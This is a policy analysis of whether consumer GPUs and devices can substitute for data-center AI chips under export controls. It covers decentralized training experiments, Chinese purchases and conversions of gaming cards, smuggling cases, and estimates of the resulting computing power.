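On paper, a billion recent phones with a TPP of 280 each would have the arithmetic speed of about 17.7 million H100s. That is more than the world's stock of Nvidia, Google and Amazon AI chips, which Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) put at about 15.7 million H100-equivalents.

Very little of this computing power is usable for training. A phone cannot run at full speed for long without overheating, and its owner needs the battery for other things. NPUs mostly work with 8-bit numbers, while training usually needs 16-bit ones. Training also needs several times as much memory as running the same model, because the chip has to store intermediate results and a correction for each parameter.

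Communication is a harder problem. Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* describes how chips in a training run update each other several times per second. Epoch AI worked out what this would mean for a 671-billion-parameter model on home internet connections with a typical upload speed of 60 megabits per second. Each update would take:

2 × 671 billion × 32 bits / 60 million bits per second ≈ 8 days

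The model needs about 235,000 updates, so training would take roughly 5,000 years.

Researchers have found ways to send much less data. A method called DiLoCo lets each machine train alone for up to 500 steps before it exchanges corrections with the others. This wastes some computing, and more as machines are added. Epoch AI roughly extrapolates that 10,000 machines would need six times as much arithmetic as a single data center for the same result.

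The best evidence on consumer hardware comes from *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026), a project of the company Pluralis Research. Between May and June 2026, the researchers trained an 8.6-billion-parameter model over the internet, with 330 machines joining and leaving over 40 days. They divided the model into seven groups of layers and gave each machine one group, so no machine had to hold the whole model. Sending the uncompressed data between groups would have taken more than three seconds per batch on a 200-megabit connection, so they compressed it to about a hundredth of its size. Machines with the same layers averaged a random 5 percent of their weights every 20 steps, in the background.

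The final model was almost as good as one trained in the usual way, and the run used its hardware 63 percent as efficiently as a group of H100s would have. But the run was small. It processed about 170,000 tokens per second, which about 26 H100s could match at their reported efficiency. Of the volunteers' machines, 55 percent had gaming cards, and the rest had workstation cards or L40S server cards. Pluralis also ran about 44 machines of its own, and at most about 60 volunteers took part at a time.

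The project required a GPU with at least 24 gigabytes of memory, 80 gigabytes of system memory and a download speed of 200 megabits per second, which ruled out phones and ordinary laptops. It also accepted only certain Nvidia cards, so it provides no evidence about Macs, though they would have had enough memory.

*Covenant-72B* (2026) describes a 72-billion-parameter model trained over ordinary internet connections on about 1.1 trillion tokens. The training took roughly 15 times as much arithmetic as the Pluralis run, but each participant had eight of Nvidia's B200 data-center GPUs. The result therefore matters more for a rule about where AI chips are than for one about what counts as an AI chip.

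The two projects weaken the argument that a chip without fast links to other chips is useless for training. Avraham and colleagues also expect larger models to be easier to split, because doubling a model's width doubles the data each machine sends but quadruples the arithmetic it does between transfers. Both projects are still far smaller than the uses of AI chips that worry governments most. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) want inspectors to be able to rule out hidden decentralized collections of AI chips, but they are concerned with uses that involve thousands of high-end chips for several months.

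The gap between internet training runs and the largest AI models could narrow. Epoch AI found that the computing used in internet training runs had grown about 20-fold a year, compared with fivefold for the largest models, but thought they were unlikely to catch up this decade. Pluralis had 612 applicants, but volunteer projects can be much larger. At its peak, Folding@home, which simulates proteins and is the largest volunteer computing project so far, could have done enough arithmetic in 100 days to train a model on the scale of GPT-4.

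Reinforcement learning suits scattered computers better. In this later stage of training, the model writes many attempts at a problem, and the developer adjusts the weights to favor the attempts that scored well. Most of the work is inference. The company Prime Intellect used more than 800 machines around the world to write the attempts for INTELLECT-2, a 32-billion-parameter model. Stored at 16 bits per parameter, that model takes 64 gigabytes, which fits in the memory of a Ryzen AI Max PC but not of any single gaming card.

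### Where the line is clear

The table compares these devices with the RTX 4090 and the H100. The TPP figures count only the NPU for the phone and the minimum laptop, and only the GPU for the M5 Ultra.

| Device | TPP | Memory (GB) | Bandwidth (GB/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| iPhone 15 Pro | 280 | 8 | 51 |
| Copilot+ laptop, minimum | 320 | 16 | about 135 |
| Ryzen AI Max+ 395 | about 1,000 | up to 128 | 256 |
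| M5 Ultra | about 1,800 | up to 512 | 1,200 |
| DGX Spark | 2,000 | 128 | 273 |
| PlayStation 5 Pro | 2,400 | 16 | 576 |
| RTX 4090 | 5,285 | 24 | 1,008 |
| H100 | 15,832 | 80 | 3,350 |

The chips in phones and ordinary laptops are clearly not AI chips for the purposes of a limit. They are far behind AI chips on arithmetic, memory and bandwidth, so a redesign that fixed one weakness would leave the others. An inspector could also recognize many of them at the factory by their transistor counts. Apple's A17 Pro has 19 billion transistors and its M4 laptop chip has 28 billion, both under the 30 billion that BIS uses to clear chips at foundries.

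Transistor count doesn't separate the best laptop chips from data-center AI chips. Apple's M3 Max, sold in MacBooks, has 92 billion transistors, more than the H100's 80 billion. According to Engadget's *Apple Mac Studio (M5 Ultra) review*, the M5 Ultra is two M5 Max chips joined together, so the same design can end up in a laptop or in an $11,299 computer that Apple advertises for running "frontier-class" AI models.

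Computers with large unified memory are therefore the unclear cases in this range. They are poor at training, slow with long prompts and too expensive for most buyers, and for now they are under every numerical limit that applies to them. But the M5 Ultra's memory bandwidth is 50 percent higher than its predecessor's. Another increase of that size would bring the bandwidth to 1,800 gigabytes per second, well above the 1,400 at which the US government reportedly began requiring export licenses for China.

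## How Chinese buyers have used consumer cards for AI

Chinese buyers have probably tried harder than anyone else to use consumer graphics cards in place of data-center GPUs, because US rules block their access to most of the better chips. The evidence runs from photographs posted on a web forum in 2023 to reports of orders worth tens of billions of dollars in late 2026. Most of it comes from anonymous sources who spoke to the Financial Times, Reuters or Bloomberg, and only a little from documents.

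### RTX 4090s rebuilt for servers

In November 2023, as US restrictions on the RTX 4090 took effect, a user of Tieba, a forum run by the Chinese search company Baidu, posted pictures from a factory that took the cards apart. According to Tom's Hardware's *Sidestepping GPU ban, Chinese factories dismantle and transform Nvidia RTX 4090*, employees moved the AD102 die and memory chips from each gaming card to a more compact circuit board with a blower, a fan that pushes air out of the end of the card. The factory sold the empty boards and coolers, some for less than $50.

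Converting an RTX 4090 to a blower card made it thinner but did not change the chip's speed or memory. Some gaming versions of the card fill four slots in a computer, while a blower version takes two, so four or more fit in a server. Someone with one card in a PC has no use for a thinner one, so the conversions are good evidence that buyers were building servers.

The factory reportedly received its cards before the restrictions took effect, in which case nobody broke an export rule. Nvidia also reportedly rushed as many cards as it could to China before the deadline.

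Tom's Hardware's *Single Chinese factory reportedly repurposed over 4,000 Nvidia RTX gaming cards* reports that one factory manager told the Financial Times he had been responsible for dismantling more than 4,000 gaming cards in December 2023, up from about 1,000 in November. Factory managers told the newspaper that their main customers were public enterprises and small AI labs that had not stocked up on data-center GPUs before the rules tightened in October. The manager knows his own output but may gain by exaggerating it, and there is no independent count. At the December rate, his factory would convert 48,000 cards a year.

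The factories were also testing the slower RTX 4090 D, which the newspaper thought might not be powerful enough to train large language models. Buyers evidently found other uses for it. In April 2025, Tom's Hardware's *Chinese data centers refurbing and selling Nvidia RTX 4090D GPUs* cited a DigiTimes Asia report that some Chinese AI data centers held large stocks of 4090 Ds with 48 gigabytes of memory, twice what Nvidia puts on the card.

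Some of these data centers were refurbishing the cards and selling them as new for up to $5,500 each, because recovering the investment through rentals would take three to five years. These sales are the clearest sign that modified gaming cards had reached commercial data centers. They also suggest that in early 2025 some operators had more of the cards than they could profitably rent out.

### The RTX 5090 and added memory

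Workshops did the same with the next generation in 2025. TechRadar's *Watch how Chinese are converting thousands of Geforce RTX 5090 cards* is based on a video from the Chinese site Bilibili in which robotic arms remove GPUs from RTX 5090s and other machines assemble them on new two-slot boards. The video is good evidence that somebody had automated the work but weak evidence of how many cards were converted, and it doesn't identify the customers. TechRadar also wrongly wrote that Nvidia had not yet released the RTX 5090 D, which the company had launched in China that January.

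The most detailed first-hand account is Gamers Nexus' *THE NVIDIA AI GPU BLACK MARKET* (2025). The hardware review outlet travelled to Hong Kong, mainland China and Taiwan, recorded more than 12 hours of interviews, and met middlemen, users and repair shops that salvage chips from broken cards. Some of the shops rebuild banned GPUs by hand with more memory than Nvidia's own versions have. The shops did not see themselves as part of a black market, because they repair graphics cards and only some of those cards are under US export controls.

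The largest claims about added memory need some caution. In September 2025 Tom's Hardware reported that sellers in China were offering RTX 5090s with 80 or 128 gigabytes instead of the standard 32. Nvidia's RTX Pro 6000, which uses the same die, has 96, so a 128-gigabyte 5090 with the same number of memory chips would need each chip to hold a third more. The 48-gigabyte version of the RTX 4090 D is much more plausible, because Nvidia sells workstation and server cards with the same die and that much memory.

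By late 2025, analysts were treating the RTX 5090 as a serious competitor to the chips Nvidia designed for China. TweakTown's *NVIDIA reportedly cuts B40 AI GPU production* relayed an estimate that Nvidia had cut its 2025 production plan for the B40, which appears to be another name for the RTX Pro 6000D, from between 1.5 and 2 million units to 900,000. The reason given was that Chinese AI companies were "largely dependent" on the RTX 5090, older Nvidia data-center GPUs and Chinese chips. This second-hand account of an analyst's view is better evidence of what the industry believed than of how many cards Chinese companies had installed.

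### Beijing's restrictions

Large Chinese companies showed little interest in the RTX Pro 6000D when Nvidia began shipping it in mid-September 2025. They were hoping that Washington would approve the B30A, a much more powerful chip. According to The Standard's *Nvidias new RTX6000D chip for China finds little favour with major firms*, JPMorgan had expected Nvidia to make about 1.5 million RTX Pro 6000Ds in the second half of 2025, and Morgan Stanley had predicted 2 million.

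Days later, the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, told companies including Alibaba to stop testing the RTX Pro 6000D and cancel their orders, according to people familiar with the matter cited in Bloomberg's *China Tells Companies to Stop Buying Nvidia Chip With AI Uses* (2025). Several companies had planned to buy tens of thousands of the cards, a small fraction of the banks' forecasts. This supports the view that the card was selling poorly even before the regulator intervened.

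Some accounts made the order sound broader than it was. The Financial Times, citing three people, initially reported that the regulator had told companies to stop buying all of Nvidia's AI chips. The newspaper later removed the word "all", and Bloomberg corrected its report, *China Tells Tech Cos to Stop Buying Nvidia AI Chips* (2025), to match. Both reports give details only about the RTX Pro 6000D.

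The Next Web's *China blocks NVIDIA’s RTX 5090D V2 imports* reported that on May 15, 2026, China stopped granting import permits for the RTX 5090 D V2, a gaming card that Nvidia makes only for the Chinese market. The Financial Times published the news on May 19, according to Trivium China's *Beijing reportedly bans imports of some gaming chips* (2026). Tom's Hardware noted that the newspaper relied on two people and a document confirming that customs had added the card to a list of banned goods. The ban is therefore better documented than the September order, which rests on anonymous sources alone. Chinese customs had published no notice and given no reason.

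The halt left Nvidia with stock that it had designed only for China and could not legally sell to its usual buyers there. Lautier, in *La Chine refuse la RTX 5090D V2*, put the card's price in China at about $2,299 and noted that the RTX 5080 had become the fastest gaming card Nvidia could still sell there. Washington had blocked the RTX 5090 and the first 5090 D, and Beijing then blocked the third version, the 5090D V2.

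Beijing has been at least as strict with data-center GPUs. *Jensen Huang is back, but China's AI chip crunch is far from over* (Kok, Yew and Ng, 2026) cites a Reuters report that Beijing withheld approval for about 600,000 H200s to enter from Hong Kong. Nvidia has since stopped shipping the H200 to China, although it holds some US licenses. The US restricts these chips to slow Chinese companies' AI work, while Beijing restricts them to make those companies buy from Huawei and its Chinese competitors.

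### One million cards in a year

In October 2026 the Financial Times, citing several people in the industry, reported that Chinese technology companies had bought more than one million Nvidia gaming and workstation GPUs that year. The cards were mainly the RTX Pro 6000D, the RTX Pro 5000 and the RTX 5090. *FT：陸企狂訂逾百萬顆NVIDIA遊戲與工作站晶片 補AI晶片缺口*, from the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網, summarizes the report in detail.

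Chinese AI companies bought gaming and workstation GPUs because Chinese suppliers could not meet demand for AI chips. Huawei, Alibaba, Baidu, Cambricon and others had more than doubled China's output in a year, and the Financial Times put the expected supply for 2026 at up to 3.5 million chips, but demand was far above 5 million. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI companies buy 1 million Nvidia gaming and workstation GPUs* describes all 3.5 million as manufactured in China, but according to 聯合新聞網 factories abroad make about one million of them. Chinese factories would therefore produce up to about 2.5 million, less than half of demand.

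The million Nvidia cards would fill up to two-thirds of the gap of at least 1.5 million by number. They would fill less of it by computing power, because the newspaper's sources rated them below Huawei's Ascend 910C on most tasks.

Those sources said the cards were good enough for simpler work such as prefill. A chatbot first reads the user's whole prompt (prefill), then writes the answer one token at a time (decoding). During prefill of a 2,000-token prompt, the chip can load each weight from memory once and use it for all 2,000 tokens, so its arithmetic speed matters most. Decoding depends mostly on memory bandwidth.

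Prefill suits gaming cards because they have a lot of arithmetic speed relative to their memory bandwidth. The RTX 5090 has 2.8 times the H20's TPP but only 45 percent of its bandwidth. An operator can therefore run prefill on gaming cards and send the resulting KV cache to chips with faster memory for decoding. For the 70-billion-parameter Llama model, the cache for a 2,000-token prompt is about 0.66 gigabytes, which an RTX 4090 can send through its PCIe slot in about 0.02 seconds. The slow links that make gaming cards bad at sharing every layer of a model therefore hardly matter for this job. In 2025 Nvidia announced a server chip based on the same principle, the Rubin CPX, which was designed for prefill and used GDDR7 memory instead of HBM, but it later shelved the chip.

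Software is another reason to buy gaming cards. Most AI programs in China were written for CUDA, Nvidia's platform for general computing on its GPUs, and CUDA runs on both GeForce cards and the H100. Huawei's alternative, CANN, is harder to learn, according to the Financial Times. CUDA's advantage may be shrinking, because DeepSeek is working with Huawei on performance and Huawei uses AI tools to translate CUDA code.

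In the statement that 聯合新聞網 quotes, Nvidia did not confirm or deny the figure of one million. It complained that US companies faced outdated American export controls and Chinese import limits, while Chinese makers of workstation chips and graphics cards had grown at an unprecedented rate since 2022.

### Why the RTX 5090 was called compliant

Both summaries of the Financial Times report list the RTX 5090 among cards that comply with US export rules. The standard RTX 5090 does not comply, because it exceeds both the TPP threshold and the reported limit on memory bandwidth.

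The description fits the two workstation cards. Nvidia designed the RTX Pro 6000D to meet the rules, and the normal RTX Pro 5000 already does. The RTX Pro 5000 has 14,080 active cores, compared with 24,064 in the RTX Pro 6000, and 1,344 gigabytes per second of memory bandwidth. Its TPP would be about 4,700 at the RTX Pro 6000's clock speed.

Buyers and distributors probably used "RTX 5090" as shorthand for several products. Until May 2026 Nvidia could legally ship the RTX 5090 D V2 to China, and The Next Web reported that AI companies without access to better chips were using it as a workaround. Standard RTX 5090s were also widely available from unofficial sellers. If buyers and distributors called all of these cards 5090s, "compliant" would be correct for the China version but not for the smuggled cards. Some standard cards may also have entered China under NAC notices, but no seller has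 reported one.

A Chinese company that buys a smuggled card in China may see nothing illegal about it. The US rules apply mainly to whoever exports the card or passes it on, and Gamers Nexus described the black market in China as "just a market".

The May import halt is compatible with the report of a million purchases. The Financial Times counted cards bought since January, so its total included more than four months in which importers could still get permits for the 5090 D V2. Cards already in China needed no new permit, and smuggled cards enter without one. The halt also applied only to the 5090 D V2, not to the RTX Pro 5000.

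The September 2025 order against buying the RTX Pro 6000D is harder to reconcile with the Financial Times report, which named the card among the main purchases. The Next Web described the order as still in force in May 2026. It had gone to the largest technology companies, so smaller companies and firms that rent out computing power may have bought the cards. Regulators may also have become more lenient as the shortage grew. By October 2026 they were asking companies whether they really needed Nvidia's next workstation card, the RTX Pro 5500, and an executive at one large company told the Financial Times that the honest answer would be yes. The question suggests that regulators were weighing each case instead of enforcing a general ban.

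### Orders for the RTX Pro 5500

Chinese tech companies have placed one of the largest orders for workstation cards ever reported, using Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500 as a workaround for export limits. The card has as many cores as the RTX 5090 and 84 gigabytes of memory, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's tech giants drop $35 billion on export-compliant Nvidia RTX Pro 5500*. With that many cores, it can stay below the 4,800 TPP threshold only if Nvidia limits its AI arithmetic, as it did with the RTX 5090 D.

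Reuters reported in October that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than 3 million Nvidia cards at about $11,400 each (*ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent place over $35 billion worth of Nvidia chip orders*, The Indian Express). Orders from all Chinese customers exceeded 6 million. Reuters's sources said the buyers wanted the cards mainly for inference. Based on specifications it had seen, Reuters judged the card similar to the RTX Pro 6000D, which Chinese companies had rejected as too expensive a year earlier. They were now ordering a similar card at a higher price because they no longer expected Washington to approve anything better.

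These orders challenge the export rules' distinction between workstations and data centers. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent do not employ 3 million designers and engineers who need workstation cards, so most of the cards will presumably go into servers. Nvidia must know this, but the test in Note 2 covers only how the maker designs and markets a card.

The order figures overstate what the companies will receive and probably what they need. The Financial Times put orders at more than 2 million before Reuters reported 6 million. One Reuters source said Nvidia had told partners to expect 5 to 10 percent of the quantities requested, and another said Nvidia could make at most 3 million of the cards for the whole world in 2027. A buyer who expects to receive a tenth of an order has good reason to order more than it needs. In November, a Bloomberg report carried in The Standard as *Nvidia China clients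 to get 1pc of ordered RTX chips* also put orders at about 6 million, worth about $70 billion, but said the companies expected only tens of thousands of cards within four months.

Part of the shortage comes from Nvidia's own priorities. Reuters reported that from 2027 the company is expected to use much of its TSMC capacity for Rubin instead of cards like the RTX Pro 5500.

Tansun Technology, a Shenzhen-listed company that provides financial software and AI computing, disclosed in a stock exchange filing on October 13 that it had agreed to buy 20,000 RTX Pro 5500s from an unnamed seller. The order would cost about $228 million at the price Reuters reported. Tansun warned that shortages and export controls could delay or reduce the deliveries.

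### Prices, shops and smugglers

Prices for gaming cards have risen well above Nvidia's launch prices since Chinese demand for AI hardware began to affect the market. The table lists the reported prices.

| Date | Card | Where sold | Reported price | Launch price | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | RTX 4090 | China | Over $2,700 | $1,599 | Tom's Hardware |
| September 2025 | RTX 5090 | China, unofficial sellers | From $3,500 | $1,999 | Tom's Hardware |
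| May 2026 | RTX 5090 | South Korea, unofficial sellers | $5,300 | $1,999 | The Next Web |
| October 2026 | RTX 5090 | Third-party resellers | From $7,199 | $1,999 | Tom's Hardware |

The price jump in November 2023 has the clearest link to export controls. The RTX 4090's price in China rose as the restrictions arrived, and buyers also turned to older cards. The price of the three-year-old RTX 3090 rose 40 percent to $986. In the United States, the RTX 4090 cost about $2,000 before the autumn sales, a quarter more than at launch.

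The link between chip bans and gaming card prices is weaker for the RTX 5090. The US blocked the H20 in April 2025, and by September the RTX 5090 cost about 75 percent more in China than its American launch price. Chinese companies had lost a good inference chip, so some probably bid for gaming cards instead. But RTX 5090s were scarce and expensive in many countries that year, and Chinese prices include value-added tax, which American list prices do not. No reported price series separates the effect of the H20 ban from the other causes.

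By October 2026, short supply had become a large part of the problem. Nvidia had reportedly stopped making the RTX 5090 and planned to replace it with a 24-gigabyte RTX 5080. The price of the discontinued RTX Pro 6000D had doubled in China, according to a Reuters source. Strong demand for AI could explain the increase, but so could the end of production.

High prices in China make smuggling from other countries profitable. Wccftech's *NVIDIA’s “Banned” RTX 5090s Mysteriously Surface in China* describes cards arriving through Malaysia, Singapore and other Southeast Asian countries, though part of its account comes from a Reddit discussion. The November 2026 rule made this route harder to use by extending US license requirements to Malaysia, Singapore and three other countries, as National Law Review explained.

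Smugglers also buy cards within the United States. Gamers Nexus interviewed a Chinese national living there who bought graphics cards, removed the GPUs and sent them to Chinese companies in violation of US export law. It also reported on a smuggler who drove through several western states with a GPU testing rig in his Prius. Micro Center's no-export form targets small purchases like these, which customs officials would not see until the goods left the country.

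In a larger case in August 2025, the Justice Department had two Chinese nationals arrested in California and accused them of smuggling tens of millions of dollars' worth of GPUs. Gamers Nexus mentions the case but doesn't divide the total between gaming cards and data-center GPUs. Gaming cards could make up very little of it, since a thousand H100s at $30,000 each would come to $30 million. Gamers Nexus also estimated the whole black market for high-end AI GPUs at billions of dollars a year, including both kinds of chip.

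### The uncertain share of gaming cards

The million cards in the Financial Times report may include few gaming cards. If Nvidia made the 900,000 B40s (RTX Pro 6000Ds) in its reduced plan for 2025, and Chinese companies avoided them at first, enough could have been left in 2026 to account for most of the million. This is a guess based on a production plan, but it matters for any exemption. A rule that exempted GeForce cards and counted workstation cards as AI chips would cover most of the purchases if the guess is right, and far fewer if most of the cards were RTX 5090s.

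The evidence on conversion factories is inconclusive. It would take about 21 factories working at the December 2023 rate to convert a million gaming cards a year, but the number of factories is unknown. Buyers can also use gaming cards without converting them, and the 2025 video shows a more automated line than the one the Financial Times described.

Sales figures are also an uncertain guide to the number of users. Some data centers resold their RTX 4090 Ds as new, so one card can be sold twice and may sit idle in between. The customers also seem to have changed, from public enterprises and small labs in 2023 to ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent in 2026, which can spread thousands of cards over many services.

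No large Chinese language model is publicly known to have been trained mainly on consumer cards. The Next Web wrote that buyers could use the RTX 5090 D V2 for training as well as inference, but it did not name a model trained on the card. *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China*, an Indian Express article, describes a study that found numerical patterns in leading Chinese open-weight models (those whose weights anyone can download). The patterns suggest that the developers trained these models on Nvidia's Blackwell hardware, which includes gaming cards. US officials had already accused DeepSeek and Moonshot AI of training on Blackwell chips, and smuggled or rented data-center GPUs are a simpler explanation than gaming cards.

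Chinese companies have also had little need to train on gaming cards while they could rent better chips abroad. Kok and colleagues reported an estimate by Sigrid Wang of Hutong Research, a Chinese advisory firm, that overseas data centers supplied about 30 percent of the AI computing available to Chinese companies. The US rule on remote access now threatens that supply. SMIC is running at 98 percent of capacity, and buyers such as DeepSeek wait more than a year for the latest chips. If the rule works as intended, Chinese developers will have more reason to find out how much training they can do on the cards they already own.

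## How much AI work a stockpile of consumer cards could do

Chinese companies reportedly bought more than one million gaming and workstation GPUs in 2026. That figure makes it possible to check a forecast IAPS made around 2024 of how many consumer GPUs Chinese buyers could collect by 2035 and how much AI work the cards could do.

### Three scenarios to 2035

IAPS simulated a "stockpiler", its term for Chinese organizations that try to obtain as many high-end consumer GPUs as they can. In the baseline scenario, the stockpiler imports cards legally and avoids provoking stricter controls. In the massive investment scenario, it spends far more and keeps broad access to the market. IAPS thought this implausible, because BIS would probably respond to imports on that scale, and treated it as an upper bound. In the improved enforcement scenario, the stockpiler has less legal access and has to smuggle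 some cards. To judge how well the cards would train large models, IAPS reviewed the technical literature and interviewed experts in distributed computing, which splits one job among many machines.

IAPS concluded that a well-funded effort could assemble hundreds of thousands or millions of consumer cards over ten years. Better policy and enforcement could cut that number to about a third. IAPS estimated that data-center GPUs would train large models about three times as fast as consumer GPUs in 2025 and about five times as fast in 2035. The stockpile would supply at most about a fifth as much computing as China's own AI chips. It would be enough to replicate GPT-4 quickly and, within five years, to train a model using as much computing as IAPS expected for GPT-5, but not to keep up with the best models.

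The threefold estimate for 2025 is close to the difference in raw speed, since the H100 has 3.0 times the TPP of the RTX 4090. IAPS evidently expected pooling to cause little further loss of performance. It expected only "somewhat inferior throughput" from consumer GPUs, mainly because of their lower theoretical performance and memory bandwidth.

### How the forecasts compare with 2026

Buyers took less than a year to reach the range that IAPS gave for a decade. The comparison is not exact, because IAPS counted gaming cards, while the 2026 total also includes workstation cards. If most of the million were RTX Pro 6000Ds, the number of gaming cards could still be in the low hundreds of thousands.

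The price advantage IAPS found, three to six times more theoretical performance per dollar, has mostly disappeared. Its estimate was about right at launch prices, when an RTX 5090 cost $0.30 per unit of TPP and a $30,000 H100 cost $1.90. At the $7,199 that resellers were asking in October 2026, the RTX 5090 costs $1.07 per unit. The RTX Pro 5500, at $11,400 and a TPP below 4,800, costs at least $2.38, more than the H100. But Chinese buyers can rarely get an H100 at the normal price. According to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), smuggled chips can resell for 1.5 to 2 times what the server maker charges. At that markup, an H100 costs $2.80 to $3.80 per unit of TPP, so the RTX Pro 5500 is still cheaper.

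IAPS also underestimated how quickly data-center GPUs would pull ahead, at least in arithmetic performance. Nvidia's best Blackwell data-center GPU has about six times the TPP of the RTX 5090, and Rubin has more than nine times. These gaps already exceed the fivefold gap in training speed that IAPS expected for 2035. Cards that comply with the export rules will fall further behind each year because their TPP cannot rise above 4,800.

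IAPS expected demand for consumer GPUs to depend mainly on Chinese alternatives. If China greatly increased its output of AI chips and built good software for them, buyers would have little reason to use consumer cards except in the short term. Output more than doubled in 2026, but demand grew faster, and the software still lags. In *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, Epoch AI describes the software for Chinese chips as bug-prone, poorly documented and unstable, and expects Chinese developers to prefer Western chips for training for at least the next few years.

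Chinese chipmakers are also short of HBM. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia has 73 times as much usable HBM as Huawei in 2026 and will still have 11 times as much in 2028. Consumer cards use GDDR instead, so they give Chinese companies more computing power without using the HBM that limits Huawei's output.

### One million cards in H100-equivalents

Analysts often add up different chips by converting them to H100-equivalents. Epoch AI does this with 8-bit operations per second, which gives the same ratios as TPP for these chips:

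H100-equivalents = number of cards × TPP per card / 15,832

A card just under the 4,800 limit is 0.30 of an H100, so a million cards that comply with the rules come to at most about 303,000 H100-equivalents. The actual total depends on the mix of cards. The next table also compares their memory with the H100's.

| One million of | H100s with the same TPP | H100s with the same memory bandwidth | H100s with the same memory capacity |
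|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 4090 | 334,000 | 301,000 | 300,000 |
| RTX 5090 | 423,000 | 535,000 | 400,000 |
| RTX 5090 D V2 | about 300,000 | 401,000 | 300,000 |
| RTX Pro 6000D | under 303,000, or under 152,000 if BIS counts it as a data-center card | about 417,000 | 1,050,000 |

A million compliant RTX 5090 D V2s match 300,000 H100s in arithmetic and 401,000 in memory bandwidth, because Nvidia had to cut the arithmetic more than the memory. H100-equivalents measure arithmetic, so they undercount these cards for work that depends on memory bandwidth. They undercount the H20 far more, because that chip has slow arithmetic and fast memory.

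The table overstates how much training gaming cards could do, because Nvidia halves their speed in the more precise 16-bit mode. In that mode, a million RTX 5090s match about 212,000 H100s instead of 423,000.

### What pooling costs in training

Data-center clusters also fall well short of their theoretical speed. *Efficient Large-Scale Language Model Training on GPU Clusters Using Megatron-LM* (Narayanan, Shoeybi and colleagues, 2021) reports reaching 52 percent of peak speed when training a trillion-parameter model on 3,072 data-center GPUs. The efficiency of a group of consumer cards should be compared with that figure, not with 100 percent.

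Within a single server, the loss is now moderate. *Efficient Training on Multiple Consumer GPUs with RoundPipe* (2026) describes software that keeps the model and some intermediate results in the server's main memory, so the cards need less of their own. RTX 4090 servers with RoundPipe reached more than 76 percent of the training speed of A800 servers running the best existing software. The RTX 4090 has 6 percent more TPP than the A800, so it delivered at least 72 percent as much training per unit of TPP.

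That comparison favors the gaming cards because they used the newer software, RoundPipe. On the A800s, RoundPipe was up to 1.47 times as fast as the existing systems. With the same software on both, the gaming cards could be much further behind, perhaps running at little more than half the A800's speed for some models.

Small memory is also less of an obstacle than it used to be. With *MegaTrain* (2026), which also uses main memory, researchers trained a 14-billion-parameter model on one RTX 3090 with 24 gigabytes. An older method ran out of memory at that size. But fitting a model in memory does not make training fast. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, and the card averaged 30 TFLOPS. One trillion tokens, a modest amount of text for a model of this size, would take:

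6 × 14 billion × 1 trillion / 30 trillion per second ≈ 89 years

A thousand such cards could do it in about a month if splitting the work among them caused no slowdown. They would take longer because recent gaming cards cannot send data directly to one another over PCIe, according to *LLMQ* (2025). LLMQ, a training system for models of 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, works around this by keeping the parameters in main memory, which every card can reach.

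Connecting many servers is harder. Suppose a 70-billion-parameter model is trained on servers with eight RTX 4090s each, and each card handles an eighth of the layers. For each update, every card has to average its corrections with the cards that hold the same layers in other servers. At 16 bits, an eighth of the model is 17.5 gigabytes. The usual method sends about twice that, so each card sends about 35 gigabytes and each server about 280. A network port that carries 400 gigabits (50 gigabytes) per second needs about 5.6 seconds to send this.

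If the server processes 32,000 tokens between updates, the arithmetic takes about 10 seconds at the cards' peak speed and 20 seconds at half of it. The exchange would add more than a quarter to the time unless the software could run it during the arithmetic. Eight H100s would finish the same arithmetic six times as fast, but operators usually give each H100 a fast network port. A buyer of gaming cards can also pay for more ports, though no published test shows how well thousands of gaming servers would work together.

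The GPT-4 forecast holds even if the cards are much less efficient than A100s. *Scaling Intelligence* (2025), a paper on data-center design, says that training GPT-4 took about 25,000 A100s for 90 to 100 days. OpenAI has not published the figures. The A100 has a TPP of 4,992, so about 26,000 compliant cards would match that cluster's arithmetic throughput. If the cards were only a quarter as efficient as A100s, training would take about 104,000 of them, or about a tenth of the million. But GPT-4 came out in 2023, and a copy would be far behind today's best models.

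### Why inference loses less

Answering one user's question doesn't depend on answering another's, so an operator can divide a million cards into small groups that never exchange data with each other. The RTX 5090 D V2 has 24 gigabytes of memory, so four of them can hold a 70-billion-parameter model at 8 bits, with 26 gigabytes left for conversations. One H100 can hold the same model with 10 gigabytes left.

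If each of the four cards holds a quarter of the layers, it reads 17.5 gigabytes per step, which takes 13 milliseconds. The operator can keep all four busy by sending through four batches of users, one behind another. With 20 users in each batch, the group produces 20 tokens every 13 milliseconds, or about 1,540 per second. The H100 has room for about 30 users with conversations of the same length, about 1,000 tokens each. It reads the whole model 48 times a second, so it produces about 1,440 tokens per second.

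Four gaming cards therefore do slightly more work than one H100. By TPP it should take 3.3 cards to match an H100, but in this example it takes about 3.7, so the loss from splitting the model is around 11 percent. Passing data between the cards takes about a hundredth of a millisecond per step. In real systems, both the gaming cards and the H100 would run slower than these peak rates.

Users served by the gaming cards would notice the slower speed, about 19 tokens per second each instead of 48. Large providers can accept this for some services, but not for those that customers buy for their speed. The speed for each user hardly matters for documents that nobody reads as they are generated.

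### China's total computing and the largest clusters

Epoch AI estimated that smugglers had brought about 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 percent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million, and that this was roughly a third of the country's AI computing power. That implies a total of about 2 million, though the figure is uncertain. A million compliant cards would equal about 15 percent of it. They would probably add to the total, because all the chip models named in Epoch's list of smuggling cases are data-center GPUs.

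ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates how much computing Chinese AI services use and divides it by the share of installed chips working at a given moment, which it puts at 10 to 30 percent, with 20 percent as the central estimate. The central estimate implies a total of about 3.7 million H100-equivalents, and a million compliant cards would equal 8 percent of that. Changing the assumed share by one percentage point moves the total by about 186,000 H100-equivalents, so an error of two points would be larger than the computing power of all the cards.

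The cards look larger next to China's own chip production. CNAS's *Unpacking the H200 Export Policy* (2026) averaged two forecasts and estimated that China would produce the equivalent of 390,000 H200s in 2026. H200s have the same TPP as H100s. On that estimate, the million cards add more than three-quarters as much computing as China's chip production that year, far above the one-fifth limit that IAPS forecast for the whole period.

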